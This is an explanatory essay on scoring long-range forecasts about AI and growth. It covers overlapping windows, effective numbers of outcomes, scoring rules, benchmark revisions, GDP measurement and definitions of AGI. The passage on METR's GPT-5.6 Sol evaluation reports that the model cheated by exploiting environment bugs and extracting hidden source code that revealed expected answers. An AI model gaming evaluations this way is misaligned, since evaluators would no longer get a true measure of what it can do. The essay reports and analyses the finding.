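Much of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell.

| Scorer | Forecasts scored | Published in advance? | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callan | Its own | Yes | Sells advice that relies on the forecasts |
| Meketa | Its own | Yes | Sells investment advice |
| Masturzo | His employer's | Mostly simulated | Promotes the firm's tool and method |
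| Dimensional | Ten firms' | Yes | Sells funds and recommends starting from historical returns |
| Portfolio Optimizer | 19 firms' average, from Sebastian | Yes | Offers averaged forecasts in its software |
| Couts and colleagues | 34 institutions', combined | Mostly | No product, but depends on institutions for data |

The verdicts tend to suit the firms that publish them. Callan says its own projections have done "not too badly". Masturzo concludes that the results amply demonstrate the tool's effectiveness and looks forward to reporting on its "continued success in 2034". Dimensional, which favours historical averages over forecasts, marks its page as advertising for readers in Switzerland. It chose a decade that suited its view, one that ended with US stocks far above their usual return. In the decades ending in 2008 and 2009, by contrast, returns fell far below Callan's projections.

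None of this makes the figures wrong. Anyone with the ten documents could recompute Dimensional's forecast errors by simple subtraction, whereas checking Masturzo's slopes would require the model and its historical inputs. Couts and colleagues have the least at stake, but they obtained much of their data under agreements that prevent them from linking results to particular managers or consultants. A pension fund can therefore learn from their work that institutions' forecasts are informative on average, but not which institution to hire.

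## Many forecasters and few independent outcomes

Suppose a firm has published a ten-year return forecast every month since January 1990. By October 2026, about 320 of these forecasts have come due, but they all cover parts of the same 37 years, which contain fewer than four non-overlapping ten-year periods. A survey in which 300 people forecast the same growth rate has only one outcome. In both cases, the number of forecasts overstates the evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the effective number of outcomes, which is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

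### Overlapping windows

The firm's January 1990 forecast covers the 120 months to December 1999, and its February forecast covers the 120 months to January 2000. The two share 119 months. If monthly returns are independent, the correlation between two J-month returns that start k months apart is

1 − k/J

for k up to J, and zero after that. Ten-year returns that start a year apart therefore have a correlation of 0.9. The crash of October 2008 falls within 120 consecutive ten-year windows, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it was wrong 120 times for a single reason.

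Under the same assumption, the average error of the 320 forecasts is about as precise as an average over three separate decades. This is slightly less precise than 37 years of data would suggest, because months near either end of the record fall within fewer windows and so count for less. Similarly, a six-year record of an AI capability measure contains three separate two-year windows, however often people make forecasts.

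Overlap makes an average score less reliable than the number of forecasts implies, without pushing it up or down, so the scorer needs a wider margin of error.

### Corrections for overlap

For n independent errors, the variance of their average is γ₀/n, where γ₀ is the variance of a single error. When the errors are correlated, it is approximately

(1/n) [γ₀ + 2 Σ wₖγₖ]

where γₖ is the covariance between errors k months apart, wₖ is a weight, and the sum runs from k = 1 to J − 1. The Hansen–Hodrick method sets every weight to 1. This is the right formula for overlap, but in a short sample the estimate can come out negative, which is impossible for a variance. The Newey–West method prevents this by using weights that shrink as the gap grows, such as 1 − k/J. The smaller weights discard some real correlation. With monthly forecasts of ten-year returns, they would make the standard error about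 18% too small even if the researcher knew every covariance exactly. In practice, the researcher has to estimate 119 covariances from fewer than four decades of data.

The block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an average score without a formula. The researcher cuts the record into blocks of consecutive forecasts, draws blocks at random (with repeats) until they make up an artificial record of the original length, and recomputes the average score. The spread of these averages over thousands of repetitions gives the estimate. Blocks of ten years preserve most of the correlation from overlap, but 27 years of forecasts contain fewer than three such blocks, so the artificial records all draw on the same few episodes.

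Even an ordinary bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow with so little data. In a 2024 tournament between forecasting bots and professional forecasters, described in Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, one bot had only about five questions' worth of forecasts. The standard t-test gave a range of −115 to 130 for its average score relative to the professionals, while the bootstrap gave a range of −4 to 10.

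*New Methods for Inference in Long-Run Predictive Regressions* gives a simpler correction, which is to divide the ordinary t-statistic by the square root of the horizon. For ten-year returns and monthly data, the divisor is √120, or about 11, so a t-statistic of 10, normally very strong evidence, falls to 0.9, which is not statistically significant. Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis (2022) also find that commonly used tests too often detect predictability when there is none.

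These corrections change the standard error and leave the estimate itself alone. That is a problem for regressions, because the estimated slope is biased too, as Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, show. Their main case is a regression of stock returns on a valuation measure such as the dividend yield. When share prices jump, the return is high and the yield falls at the same moment. In a short sample, this link makes the yield appear to predict later returns even if it doesn't. If it truly predicts nothing, the expected slope from overlapping data is

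bias = −(1/T) [J(1 + φ) + 2φ(1 − φᴶ)/(1 − φ)] × σᵤᵥ/σᵥ²

Here T is the number of months in the sample, and φ is the monthly persistence of the yield. σᵤᵥ is the covariance between surprises in returns and in the yield, and σᵥ² is the variance of the yield surprises. Since σᵤᵥ is negative, the bias is positive. At long horizons, the bias grows in proportion to J/T, the horizon as a share of the sample.

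With the paper's estimates for US dividend yields from 1947 to 2009, the formula gives a bias of about 0.31 at a five-year horizon. A yield 10% above normal (for example, 3.3% instead of 3%) would appear to predict an extra 3 percentage points of return over five years, even if it had no predictive value. After Boudoukh and colleagues subtract the bias, the slopes are small. They were surprised to find that overlapping data give a more biased slope than separate windows do, by up to 20%. Someone scoring published forecasts can avoid this bias by averaging the errors instead of fitting a slope.

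Testing a model at several horizons also gives little more evidence than testing it at one, because the results are highly correlated. *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, by Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw, reports that when the predictor is as persistent as the dividend yield, the slope estimates for one-year and two-year returns have a correlation of 99%, and those for one-year and five-year returns have a correlation of 94%.

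### Forecasters who share an outcome

Now suppose 300 people forecast average growth over the coming decade. Each person's error has a part that everyone shares, because growth surprises them all, and an individual part. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the individual part half a point, any two people's errors have a correlation of

ρ = 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8.

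The average of N errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ has a variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For independent errors, it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 300 people and a correlation ρ of 0.8, the effective number is about 1.25. Surveying more people hardly changes it, because its upper limit is 1/ρ, or 1.25. A bigger survey measures people's expectations more precisely, but it adds almost no evidence about whether people like them tend to forecast too high or too low.

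Questions can be correlated, just as forecasters can. Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox by the end of 2024. Most answers would be yes if the virus spread widely and no if it stayed contained. A tournament with questions on whether AI will pass each of 15 tests by 2030 has the same problem, because rapid progress would make most of the answers yes.

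Metaculus proposes giving such questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether growth will exceed 2%, 4% or 6%, each gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three questions then count as 1.5 and 64 questions as about 6. Treating these as effective numbers of questions implies a correlation of 0.5 in the group of three and about 0.15 in the group of 64. Larger groups are not necessarily less correlated, and Metaculus concedes that the weights are partly subjective. But ignoring the correlation means assuming it is zero, which is usually worse. In the 2024 tournament, the weights moved one bot from 13th to 6th place and another from 18th to 36th, although the second had answered more than 100 questions.

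### How long it takes to tell two forecasters apart

The shared part of the error matters less when the aim is to compare two forecasters, because both face the same surprise. It doesn't disappear, though. Suppose that one forecaster always predicts decade-average growth of a and another always predicts a higher figure b. Over n decades with average growth ȳ, the second forecaster's total squared error minus the first's is

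Σ(y − b)² − Σ(y − a)² = 2n(b − a) × ((a + b)/2 − ȳ).

The first forecaster therefore has the better score whenever average growth is below the midpoint of the two forecasts. For forecasts of 2.0% and 2.5%, the midpoint is 2.25%.

Assume that decade-average growth really is centred on 2%, with a standard deviation σ of 1 point, and that decades are independent and normally distributed. In any one decade, growth then exceeds 2.25% about 40% of the time, which puts the worse forecaster ahead. Over n decades, the standard deviation of the average shrinks to σ/√n. For the better forecaster to be ahead with 95% probability, the midpoint must lie 1.645 of these standard deviations above 2%, which requires

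n = (2 × 1.645 × σ / (b − a))².

| Forecasts | Chance that the better one leads after one decade | Decades needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 2.5% | 60% | 43 |
| 2% and 3% | 69% | 11 |
| 2% and 4% | 84% | 3 |
| 2% and 10% | Over 99.9% | 1 |

Doubling the gap between two forecasts divides the waiting time by four. A finance ministry can therefore score confident forecasts of 2% and 10% within a decade, but it cannot realistically settle a dispute between 2.0% and 2.5% this way. The table uses a lenient standard, under which the better forecaster only has to be ahead. A conventional test at the 5% level would need about 99 decades of data to detect the difference between 2.0% and 2.5% four times out of five, and about six decades for 2% and 4%.

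Scoring growth every year instead of every decade doesn't show any sooner which of two forecasters is better. If years are independent, annual scoring gives ten times as many outcomes, but each has ten times the variance of the decade's average, and the two effects cancel. Another scoring rule wouldn't be faster either. For two normal forecasts with the correct spread, the difference in squared errors is proportional to the difference in log scores, which is the log of the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test for choosing between the two forecasts.

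Adding countries helps, but not in proportion to their number. If growth in 20 countries has an average correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.9 independent countries, and the 43 decades fall to 23.

The calculation also assumes that one forecaster is exactly right. If growth is centred on 2.2%, the forecast of 2.0% is only slightly better than the forecast of 2.5%, and the wait is much longer than 43 decades. With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 1, all the waiting times quadruple. The calculation also assumes that the centre stays at 2% throughout the test, which many forecasters of AI-driven growth deny.

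Two forecasters can also disagree only slightly even when their headline numbers are far apart. Suppose an economist gives explosive growth in the next decade a 5% chance and an AI researcher gives it 30%. If it doesn't happen, the economist gave the actual outcome a 95% chance and the researcher gave it 70%, so the result favours the economist by odds of only 1.36 to 1. It would take ten such decades in a row to reach 20 to 1. A single decade of explosive growth would favour the researcher by 6 to 1.

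### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

So far, both forecasters have answered the same questions. In practice, people choose their questions, join late and leave early. A person's average Brier score therefore depends partly on which events he or she chose to forecast, as *An IRT forecasting model* points out. (IRT is item response theory, which psychologists developed to score students who sit different exams.)

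A forecaster can get a better average Brier score by picking easy questions. If an event has probability q, the best possible report has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster with an average of 0.09 who wants to lower it should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if he or she knows that probability exactly. Most of the important questions about AI and growth probably fall in that range.

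The cleanest remedy is to compare two forecasters only on questions that both answered, and to average the differences between their scores. A hard question raises both scores, so the effect of its difficulty largely cancels in the difference. If the two forecasters' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, pairing them cuts the variance of the comparison by a factor of ten, as much as asking ten times as many questions would.

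When Metaculus used this method to compare bots with professional forecasters, a simple bot called mf-bot-3 ranked first, although it ranked 40th among the bots. One reason was a question about whether a song would win a music award. mf-bot-3 gave it a 1% chance, while the typical bot gave it 62%. The song won, and mf-bot-3's score among the bots fell sharply. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the paired comparison. The bot's first place was weak evidence in any case, because the 95% interval for its average lead ran from −14 to 28.

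When forecasters share too few questions for a paired comparison, a scorer can adjust for question difficulty instead. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts questions about future events to language models and people. Some questions come from prediction platforms and the rest from data series such as interest rates. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) initially had everyone answer the same questions, and filled in missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast on platform questions and 50% on the others. But new models appear constantly, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a live evaluation can take months or longer, so models released a year apart have rarely answered the same questions.

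The benchmark therefore switched to the difficulty-adjusted Brier score that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe. For questions from data series, they fit the model

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

to all the scores at once. Say Anna and Ben both answer question 1 and score 0.10 and 0.20, while Ben and Carl both answer question 2 and score 0.30 and 0.20. Anna and Carl each beat Ben by 0.10, so the model rates them equal, although they share no question and Anna's raw score is half of Carl's.

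The comparison between Anna and Carl depends entirely on Ben. If Ben had a bad day on question 1, Anna looks better than she is. ForecastBench relies on long chains of such comparisons. Its superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the reported gap between their scores (0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5) is extrapolated through the models in between. Comparing growth forecasters from the 1990s with those of the 2020s would need a similar chain of people whose skill had stayed the same for decades.

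On platform questions, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price, so a forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the market's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that in the institute's own validation simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

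Dominus also finds that subtracting the market's Brier score makes forecasters look better on hard questions, because when the market's score is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. The effect on the superforecasters is tiny. They had more questions with uncertain prices and fewer with near-certain ones than the pool as a whole, but Dominus estimates that these differences nearly cancel. The conversion to the published scale had a larger effect. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 out of 100. Their forecasts and adjusted score didn't change, but the conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen. Forecasts of AI and growth have no market price, so a scorer would have to subtract the error of a baseline instead.

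Forecasters also drop out, and those who stay are not a random sample. People who start badly may lose interest, which makes the remaining group look better than the original one. For a long-run forecast, the simplest solution is to keep each forecaster's last forecast and score it once the outcome is known, even if they have stopped taking part.

Early scores can also mislead because a question about whether an event will happen by a deadline can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only at the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions that ask whether various events will happen within ten years, each with a true probability of 20%. After one year, about two of the events have happened and the other questions are still open. On those two questions, a forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who correctly says 20% has a worse score of 0.64. The better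 forecaster takes the lead only at the end of the decade, with 0.16 against 0.25, when about 80 questions resolve as no. Many questions about AI milestones have this form, so an early leaderboard will favour whoever expects the fastest progress. Metaculus therefore leaves each question out of the rankings until its scheduled end date, even if the event has already happened.

### Luck among hundreds of forecasters

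In a hypothetical tournament, 300 equally skilled people answer 50 independent questions. Every event has a true probability of 20%, but nobody knows this. On each question, each person tosses a coin and forecasts either 10% or 30%. If ten of the 50 events happen, the average Brier score is 0.17. Someone who knew the true probability and always forecast 20% would score 0.16.

The standard deviation of a person's score around the group average is 0.08 for one question, and 0.08/√50, or about 0.011, over 50 questions. The best of 300 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.9 standard deviations better than the mean. The luckiest coin-tosser can therefore expect a score of about 0.14, well ahead of the person who knows the truth, and more than 50 of the 300 will beat that person. The expected number who do so falls below one only with about 500 questions. With five questions,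 about nine of the 300 would pick the better answer every time.

Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each score towards the group mean:

estimate = group mean + w × (own score − group mean), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n).

Here τ² is the variance of true skill between people, s² is the variance due to luck on one question, and n is the effective number of questions. In the example everyone is equally skilled, so τ² and w are both zero, and the best estimate for the winner is the group average. If true skill had a standard deviation of 0.01, w would be 0.44 after 50 questions, and a winner who scored 0.14 would get an estimate of about 0.157. After five questions, w would be only 0.07, so forecasters should get nearly the same rating whatever their scores.

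With so few outcomes, the choice of group matters a great deal. An AI researcher's estimate will differ depending on whether the scorer shrinks it towards the mean of AI researchers or the mean of all forecasters, and it may reflect little besides that choice.

Significance tests need a correction as well. If 300 forecasters are no better than a baseline and a scorer tests each at the 5% level, about 15 will appear to beat it. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each forecaster would need a p-value below 0.00017. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank/m, and treats every result up to that rank as significant. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of those results should be false positives on average.

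Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price that forecasters could see, using the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for multiple comparisons. It found 442 entries significantly worse than the price and none significantly better. An AI system called Cassi came closest to being significantly better, with a p-value of 0.004, but the smallest of 527 p-values would have to be below about 0.0001 to be significant. The superforecasters' median forecast had a p-value of 0.017.

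Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi do not need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were part of the benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard, so the selection that the correction is meant to offset had already happened.

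Early leads can vanish quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only the questions from data series. A month later only one still did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result.)

To avoid running multiple tests, Metaculus planned to choose a team of the best bots using only questions that the professionals hadn't answered, and then to compare that team with the professionals once, on questions the professionals had answered. Long-run forecasters don't have enough outcomes to set half of them aside, but they can still get much of the benefit by naming the comparison they care about before any results are in.

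### Prizes and improper rules

Luck also affects how people forecast if only the winners get a prize. Suppose 300 people all believe that growth over the next decade has an 80% chance of being around 2% and a 20% chance of being around 8%. If they all give honest medians near 2%, each has less than a 1-in-300 chance of being closest. Anyone who says 8% instead has a 20% chance of winning. A prize for the lowest absolute error therefore gives people a reason to misreport their medians, even though scoring each person by absolute error would reward honest ones.

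Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions, 31 players and prizes for the top three. One player knew the exact probability distribution of every outcome. This player finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting the forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The incentive to distort became much weaker once the tournament had more than about ten questions, but a tournament on the long-run effects of AI might not have ten independent outcomes. Organizers can remove the incentive by paying everyone an amount that depends linearly on a proper score, with no extra reward for rank.

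Rank-based prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. One of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters told the researchers that he or she had begun to comment less, especially in tournaments with prize money. The organizers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress eventually required participants to publish at least three comments.

Some platforms use a scoring rule that isn't proper. ForecastBench's 0-to-100 scale, the Brier Index, is a non-linear transformation of the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), then withdrew the claim after a reader objected. On a single question, the index is equivalent to the linear score, so it rewards exaggeration. The institute notes that its ranking is unaffected, but paying people according to the index would be a mistake.

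A more serious case is the rule that Good Judgment Open and several other platforms used when Sempere and Lawsen examined them. It averages a forecaster's Brier score over the days the forecast was active and multiplies the result by the share of the question's life that those days cover. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as no. A forecaster reports p for two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% from then on. If the event happens, the question's whole life was two weeks, so the early forecast gets full weight. If it doesn't, those two weeks are only 2/52 of the total. The expected score is

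0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

and the value of p that minimizes it is 74%, when the honest report is 10%.

Questions about whether something will happen "by 2050" are especially vulnerable, because they can resolve early only as yes. For example, a 25-year question might ask about an event that has a 1% chance of happening at the end of the first year and no chance after that. Under this rule, which divides by the question's actual length, the best report for the first year is about 20%. Dividing by the scheduled length instead gives the early forecast the same weight whether or not the event happens, so the best report is again 1%.

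## Resolution criteria that must last for decades

All the scores so far assume that somebody can look up the outcome. Resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as the outcome, who decides it, and which source they use. Careful wording is usually enough for a question about next month, but over twenty years the source may disappear or the words may change meaning.

When the foundation Open Philanthropy looked into the accuracy of long-range forecasts, it found many old ones too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was for a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts could also be hard to score. In a 1967 forecast, the US population aged 14 and over was expected to reach about 232 million by 2000. The researchers who checked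 it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

| Kind of criterion | Example | How it can fail over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistic | US growth averages over 5% a year in the 2040s | The agency redefines the figure or stops publishing it |
| Benchmark score | A model passes a given score on a test | Models reach the top of the scale, or the developers correct, replace or abandon the test |
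| Real-world event | AI solves a famous mathematical problem | Something happens that only half fits the description, or confirmation takes years |
| Judgement of a future panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | The words change their meaning and the members leave |

### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks tend to fail soonest. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes one of the most closely watched. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR has each model attempt a suite of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits the curve

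p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The measure appeals to long-range forecasters because a percentage score stops at 100, while a horizon could grow to months or years.

METR has to keep changing its task suite because the tasks do not get harder as AI models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Neither model had changed, but the ratio between their horizons rose from 16 to 59. A question asking whether any model released by August 2025 would have a horizon longer than three hours would resolve no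 on the old suite and yes on the new one.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) then tried other defensible choices. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, and other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Treating Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its horizon to 9 hours, although these results are strictly better than its real ones. This happens because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

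The figures are least certain for the best models because the suite has few tasks hard enough for them. No task takes longer than 30 hours, and The Decoder counts only five that take 16 hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also doesn't promise to measure every model, and it has listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a figure. A question about the highest horizon METR will report by some date can therefore resolve as no just because METR hasn't measured the relevant model.

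*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure again in November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should let the measure estimate longer horizons, but a forecaster who predicted the 2030 horizon in early 2025 now has to say which of several versions of the measure the forecast referred to.

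### One forecast scored under three outcomes

The June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single unwritten rule can matter. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

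METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a median of 16 hours, with a normal distribution on a scale of doublings and a standard deviation of one doubling. This puts about two-thirds of the probability between 8 and 32 hours. A bolder forecaster predicts a median of 64 hours with the same spread. The CRPS below is in doublings.

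| Cheating attempts | Horizon | CRPS, median of 16 hours | Log score, median of 16 hours | CRPS, median of 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 0.33 | −1.0 | 1.94 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 1.60 | −3.2 | 0.24 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Over 3.51 | Below −9.2 | Over 1.53 |

Under METR's standard rule, the result favours the 16-hour forecast by odds of about 20 to 1. If the cheating attempts are discarded, it favours the 64-hour forecast by 10 to 1, and if they are counted as successes, by more than 400 to 1. No scoring rule can resolve this, because the disagreement is about which outcome occurred.

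METR's estimate of how fast the time horizon doubles is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This favours questions about the horizon's growth over questions about its level, provided the question writer also fixes the task suite. METR's change to the suite in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

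Even on one task suite, doubling the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Corrected and disputed benchmarks

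Other benchmarks have had similar trouble. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first waves of LEAP, the standing expert panel, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. Scoring 75% on the original set is a different achievement from scoring 75% on the corrected one, and the forecasters could not have known that there would be two versions.

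A model can also get two scores on the same benchmark on the same day, depending on the harness, which is the software that feeds the model its task and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive games. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's methods for managing context. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. A question on whether any model would pass 90% in 2026 needs to specify the harness, which few question writers would have thought to do a year earlier.

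### Official statistics

GDP has a far longer history and a public agency to maintain it, but its figures change after publication. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) releases its first estimate of a quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends. It revises that estimate in each of the next two months and again every September, and it revises the whole historical series roughly every five years. The first estimate of a quarter's annualized growth differs from the latest one by more than a percentage point on average, but most of this noise averages out over a decade.

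Errors caused by changes of definition don't average out over time. In 2013, the BEA began to count research and development as investment. Together with the other changes made that year, this raised the level of GDP in 2012 by 3.6%. The BEA recalculated earlier years as well, so measured growth changed little. But taking the starting level from an old release and the final level from a new one would have added about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth over a decade. If true growth was 2.0%, a forecast of 2.5% would then have scored better than a forecast of 2.0%. When Nigeria updated its accounts in 2014, its measured GDP rose by 89%, and the same mistake would have added more than 6 points a year.

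The 2025 version of the international standard for national accounts changes the definition of GDP again by treating data as an asset, and countries are expected to start adopting it around 2030. Anyone who forecasts 2050 GDP today is therefore forecasting a figure that statisticians will compute differently.

A harder problem arises when prices change quickly. Statisticians calculate real GDP by valuing each year's output at the same prices, so the growth rate depends on which year's prices they use. Suppose an economy produces $5 worth of AI services and $95 worth of everything else. A year later, it produces ten times as many AI services at a tenth of the price, and 2% more of everything else at unchanged prices.

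| Method | Measured growth |
|---|---|
| Prices of the first year | 47% |
| Prices of the second year | 7% |
| Geometric mean of the two, as in the US accounts | 25% |
| Any of these, if statisticians miss the fall in the price of AI | 2% |

Computers once had this effect on a smaller scale. The economist Karl Whelan calculated that US growth in 1998 would have been 4.5% at 1995 prices and 37% at 1970 prices. By then the BEA had switched to updating its price weights every year, which avoids the largest distortions.

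The last row of the table is the more worrying one for AI. Statisticians have to judge how much better this year's product is than last year's before they can say how much its price has fallen. If a service becomes free, there is no spending left to adjust for quality. A household that replaces a $300 consultation with free advice from a chatbot may be better off while measured GDP goes down. Someone who forecasts 10% growth because of such services could be scored as wrong even if people's lives improve as much as they expected.

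GDP can also jump for reasons that have little to do with production. Ireland reported growth of 26% for 2015, largely because a few multinational companies had moved intellectual property there. A small country that hosts a large AI company could report a similar jump.

A growth question should name the data vintage, meaning the figures as they stood on a particular date. Using the first release resolves the question soonest and stays closest to the definition the forecaster had in mind, but first releases are the noisiest. A question that specifies "the latest figures" has no final answer, because each revision can change it. A sensible wording for the 2040s would be the average annual growth in US real GDP from 2040 to 2050, with both levels taken from the BEA release current on 31 December 2052. That date leaves time for two September revisions, and using a single release avoids mixing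 vintages. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives old releases, so anyone could check the answer later.

The record should also include the figures that forecasters saw. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. The source then revised its estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. An expert who meant "nine times today's level" would have forecast 37% if LEAP had given 4.1% as the current level.

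### Real-world events and definitions of AGI

Some outcomes can be judged without a continuing data series. In 2010, Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made a bet about self-driving cars. Lee won when it came due in March 2026, so two people can settle a question sixteen years later if both still want to.

Forecasts are harder to score when it is unclear whether or when the event happened. LEAP's median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The institute that offers the prizes waits at least two years after publication for mathematicians to accept a proof, so a correct proof from 2039 might still be awaiting acceptance at the deadline. Whether AI's help was substantial may depend on how the human co-authors describe their own work.

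The arrival of AGI is the most important event of this kind. Metaculus has two well-known questions about it, each with a different list of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the job-based definition of AGI used for LEAP.

| | Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Metaculus, "general" AI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No separate test |
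| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns; 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam and 90% on average; 90% on interview-level coding problems | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks |
| Other conditions | Explores all of an old Atari game after limited practice | Assembles a complicated model car | Commercially available, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
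| Who decides | Question administrators, from test results | Question administrators, from test results | A majority of panelists |
| Median date in 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates come from its July 2026 question list. Metaculus and LEAP ask different people, so the definitions account for only part of the gap. But the dates for the two Metaculus questions are four years apart, which shows that the choice of tests matters even on one platform.

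A list of tests protects a question from changes in how people use the word "AGI". But the system has to pass every test, so a single unavailable or faulty one can prevent the question from resolving correctly. The Loebner Prize has not taken place since 2019, and the MMLU exam has wrong answers in its key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports errors in 57% of the virology questions examined, so a system with perfect knowledge of virology might score below the required 75%. Requiring every test also means that a Metaculus forecast of "general" AI depends on whichever test takes longest to pass, which could be the model car test.

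### Questions that a future panel decides

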